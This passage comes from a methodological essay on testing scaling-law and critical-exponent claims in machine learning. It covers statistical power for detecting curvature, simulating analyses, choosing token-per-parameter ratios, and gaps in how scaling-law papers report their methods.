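| It belongs to a universality class | Several separately measured exponents and a scaling function, all with errors | Other classes with the same exponents | One exponent or scaling function that disagrees by more than its error |

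The tail of a distribution has no residuals to plot, so the evidence for the first row comes from comparing the power law with a log-normal and similar alternatives above the cutoff.

The last column is useful only if researchers put numbers in it before they see the results. They should also check that their planned data could produce the refuting result.

### Planning the range and the number of points

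The bent curve used to examine R-squared, ln y = a − αu − κu² with u = ln x, gives a quick estimate of what a study can detect. Let n points lie evenly over a log-width W, the natural logarithm of the largest size divided by the smallest, and let σ be the random scatter in ln y. The standard error of κ is then about

σ·√180/(√n·W²).

The local slope changes by 2κW across the window, so the standard error of that change is 2σ·√180/(√n·W). With ten points and 0.5 per cent noise, the change must exceed about 0.037 over one decade, or about 0.018 over two, to be detected at two standard errors (own calculation). Loss exponents are often between 0.05 and 0.1, so the slope could change by 37 to 74 per cent of its value over one decade without being detected.

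A drift of exactly two standard errors is still missed half the time. To be detected 80 per cent of the time, a drift must be about 0.052 over one decade or 0.026 over two. The formula slightly overstates the drift needed when n is small. With ten points, including one at each end of the window, all these figures fall by about 17 per cent (own calculation).

Assuming noise of 0.5 per cent may be too optimistic, because Choshen and colleagues report variation of up to 3.5 per cent between random starting points. If the typical scatter is 1 per cent, every drift given above doubles. Training a few small models several times to measure the scatter is therefore worthwhile before planning the rest.

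Widening the range helps more than adding points. To detect a drift of 0.01 in the exponent at two standard errors with 0.5 per cent noise, a study needs about 136 points over one decade, 34 over two, or 15 over three (own calculation).

A fit that includes the irreducible loss needs more data than this, because that term can account for part of the bend. Leaving it out reduces the data needed, but Barkeshli and colleagues warn that doing so can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its correct value.

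### Simulating the whole analysis

The formula covers one kind of bend and one simple test. For other rivals, researchers can simulate the study before running it:

1. Fit the rival to pilot runs or published data, to get realistic constants.
2. Generate losses from it at the planned sizes and add realistic noise.
3. Run the whole analysis, including any search for a straight window, removal of outliers and choice between formulas.
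4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and count how often the analysis reports a power law.
5. Do the same with data from a true power law, to see how often the analysis recognises one.

As an example, take a loss that falls by the same amount with every decade and has a local slope of 0.076 in the middle of the window. Suppose that the analyst trains ten models and reports a power law unless the curvature term exceeds two standard errors. This case is simple enough to calculate the share of false reports that a simulation would approach (own calculation):

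| Range | 0.5% noise | 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| One decade | 87% | 93% |
| Two decades | 6% | 59% |
| Three decades | Below 0.1% | 2% |

A true power law would pass this test about 95 per cent of the time. A longer window helps a great deal, but only if the noise is small enough.

Step 3 is the easiest to cut short, and skipping the search for a straight window undercounts false reports. For a claim of criticality, the simulated data should come from a smooth crossover or from a null model, such as the unconnected neurons that produced critical-looking avalanches.

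If the real values depend on one another, simulated datasets made of independent draws stay too close to the fitted curve. Altmann describes a way to preserve the dependence for whole-number data. The likelihood of a power law depends on such data only through the product of the values. One can therefore generate new sequences that have the same product, and so the same likelihood for every exponent, while keeping the pattern in which larger and smaller values follow each other. The test compares the real sequence with the generated ones, and was particularly useful for small samples.

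### Placing the runs

A study can have enough runs but choose poor combinations of model size and data amount. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the model-size and data terms of the Chinchilla formula shrink together as the models grow, and the fit cannot separate them when the exponents α and β are nearly equal.

Suppose the model-size and data terms of the loss both have an exponent of 0.35 and add up to 0.4 for some model. If the model-size term makes up three quarters of that sum, training the same model on ten times as many tokens would reduce the sum to 0.34. If it makes up only one quarter, the sum would fall to 0.23 (own calculation). Both versions fit runs at 20 tokens per parameter equally well.

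Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, derived a check that researchers can make before training. Let k be the number of tokens per parameter. The variance of k^(−β) over the planned ratios should be at least

(1 + mean of k^(−2β))²/100,

where 100 is the chosen limit on the condition number, which measures how unevenly the data determine A and B. With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 200 narrowly fail, while 5 and 200 pass easily (own calculation).

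Of 24 published designs, 11 passed the check and 13 failed. The Chinchilla design, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models, and designs that did not keep to fixed ratios predicted held-out losses better in 97 per cent of comparisons. But the check is exact only in the limit of equal exponents, and the largest model had only 77 million parameters. Most of the failing designs missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues take this to mean that the split between the two terms is weakly determined, not that the fit is unusable. A forecast at the same ratio as the training runs does not need that split.

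Researchers can also choose runs one at a time. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps several plausible fits to the runs so far, then picks the next run that should most reduce the uncertainty at the target scale, allowing for its cost. On eight groups of tasks, this method often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the available runs while using about 10 per cent of their total budget.

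The method assumes that the formula is right, so it favours runs that narrow the estimates of the constants over runs that would show that the formula is wrong. Adding fits of rival formulas to the plausible set might fix this.

### What scaling-law papers leave out

Readers can check few of these points when a paper omits them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 used a power law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute, although the choice of count explains much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla. Most papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50, and most of the 51 reported no meaningful validation of their law.

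In the survey, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer also tested how much such details matter. They changed one decision at a time and refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on the range of ratios in the data. Fitting only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10²² operations. Fitting only models with at least 22 gave a best ratio above 22. Neither subset included the usual value of 20.

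Starting values also mattered. On the Chinchilla runs, a search started from the published constants returned almost the same values, although a search from the full grid found a better fit. An analyst who starts from a published law can therefore appear to replicate it. Changing the function that measures the fitting error usually had a smaller effect, and the approximation C = 6ND for training compute made no visible difference.

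These experiments show that the fits are fragile, but not which choices are correct. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer say that no set of choices guarantees a good fit. They judged their own fits mainly by comparing them with published laws, including the original Chinchilla fit, whose parameter search had stopped too early. They also recommend a fixed learning rate, or one set by a fixed formula, because tuning it for each model made their fits less stable. That advice is doubtful when the goal is to measure the exponent. Porian and colleagues found that tuning the optimizer for each model size changed the exponent, so a stable fit to untuned models could be consistently wrong.

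By my count, their checklist has 24 questions in four groups. The first group covers the formula, its variables and constants, and the reasoning behind it. The second covers the number and sizes of the models, their data, how researchers counted parameters and compute, and the training settings. The third covers which checkpoints and scores researchers used and whether they altered the scores. The last covers the fitting method, its starting values, any dropped points, and how researchers checked the law.

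### What to add for critical exponents

The checklist was written for loss curves, and claims about critical exponents need four additions.

Authors should report their fit window and when they chose it. The checklist covers dropped points, but not whether authors dropped them after seeing the result. For fits near a transition, they should report the same for the smallest network size and the method for locating the critical point.

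They should name the null model that they put through the same analysis and report its exponents alongside the real ones.

Researchers should count every free parameter, including those that do not appear in the formula. A data collapse has three obvious ones, the critical point and two exponents. Choosing both ends of the fitting window and the smallest size by hand brings the total to six, by my count.

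Researchers should report the full range of fits nearly as good as the best one. The method of Mlodozeniec and Frei does this for loss forecasts. For a critical exponent, the range should include every acceptable critical point and window.

Authors can at least say what their error bars cover. Cagnetta and colleagues note that a bootstrap over only three points is nearly meaningless, and describe the error bar in that case as uncertainty from the choice of window. Forecast intervals need the same care, because ordinary least-squares intervals assume that the formula still holds beyond the fitted range. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that these intervals were too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute.

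### Are these standards too strict?

Researchers doing exploratory work or engineering forecasts may reasonably object that they cannot meet all these requirements. If every law had to pass a strict test, all would fail once the data sets were large enough. Altmann instead recommends comparing a law's usefulness with that of other simple formulas, and demanding stronger evidence only for stronger claims. For the least ambitious uses, such as showing that a distribution is not Gaussian, Altmann suggests considering whether a law is needed at all, since another summary statistic may be enough.

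Researchers exploring data need to try different fitting windows and order parameters. This does no harm if they describe the result as exploratory and then confirm it on new runs with those choices fixed. Confirmation is usually practical for critical exponents because most of the networks in those studies are small. Fixing the windows and listing other fits that are about as good require no extra training.

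A forecaster needs to meet only the requirements in the second row of the table. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise judges a scaling law by its predictions at the scale where people will make decisions. This test can still be strict. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in an open scaling suite, reports that the team recorded a forecast in advance for its largest run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss.

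If the local slope in compute is about 0.05, an error of 0.2 per cent in the loss corresponds to only about 4 per cent of the compute (own calculation). The forecast is impressive, and recording it beforehand took almost no effort. But it is only one forecast, and its error is much smaller than the largest differences between random seeds that Choshen and colleagues report. Either this training recipe has much less noise or luck played a part. The team trained models from several random seeds at its larger budgets, which should help to show which explanation is right.

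The objection is weakest when researchers use an exponent to infer a mechanism or a universality class. The next large training run will show whether an engineer's forecast was wrong, but it won't automatically test a universality class, so a wrong assignment can go uncorrected until someone deliberately tries to refute it.
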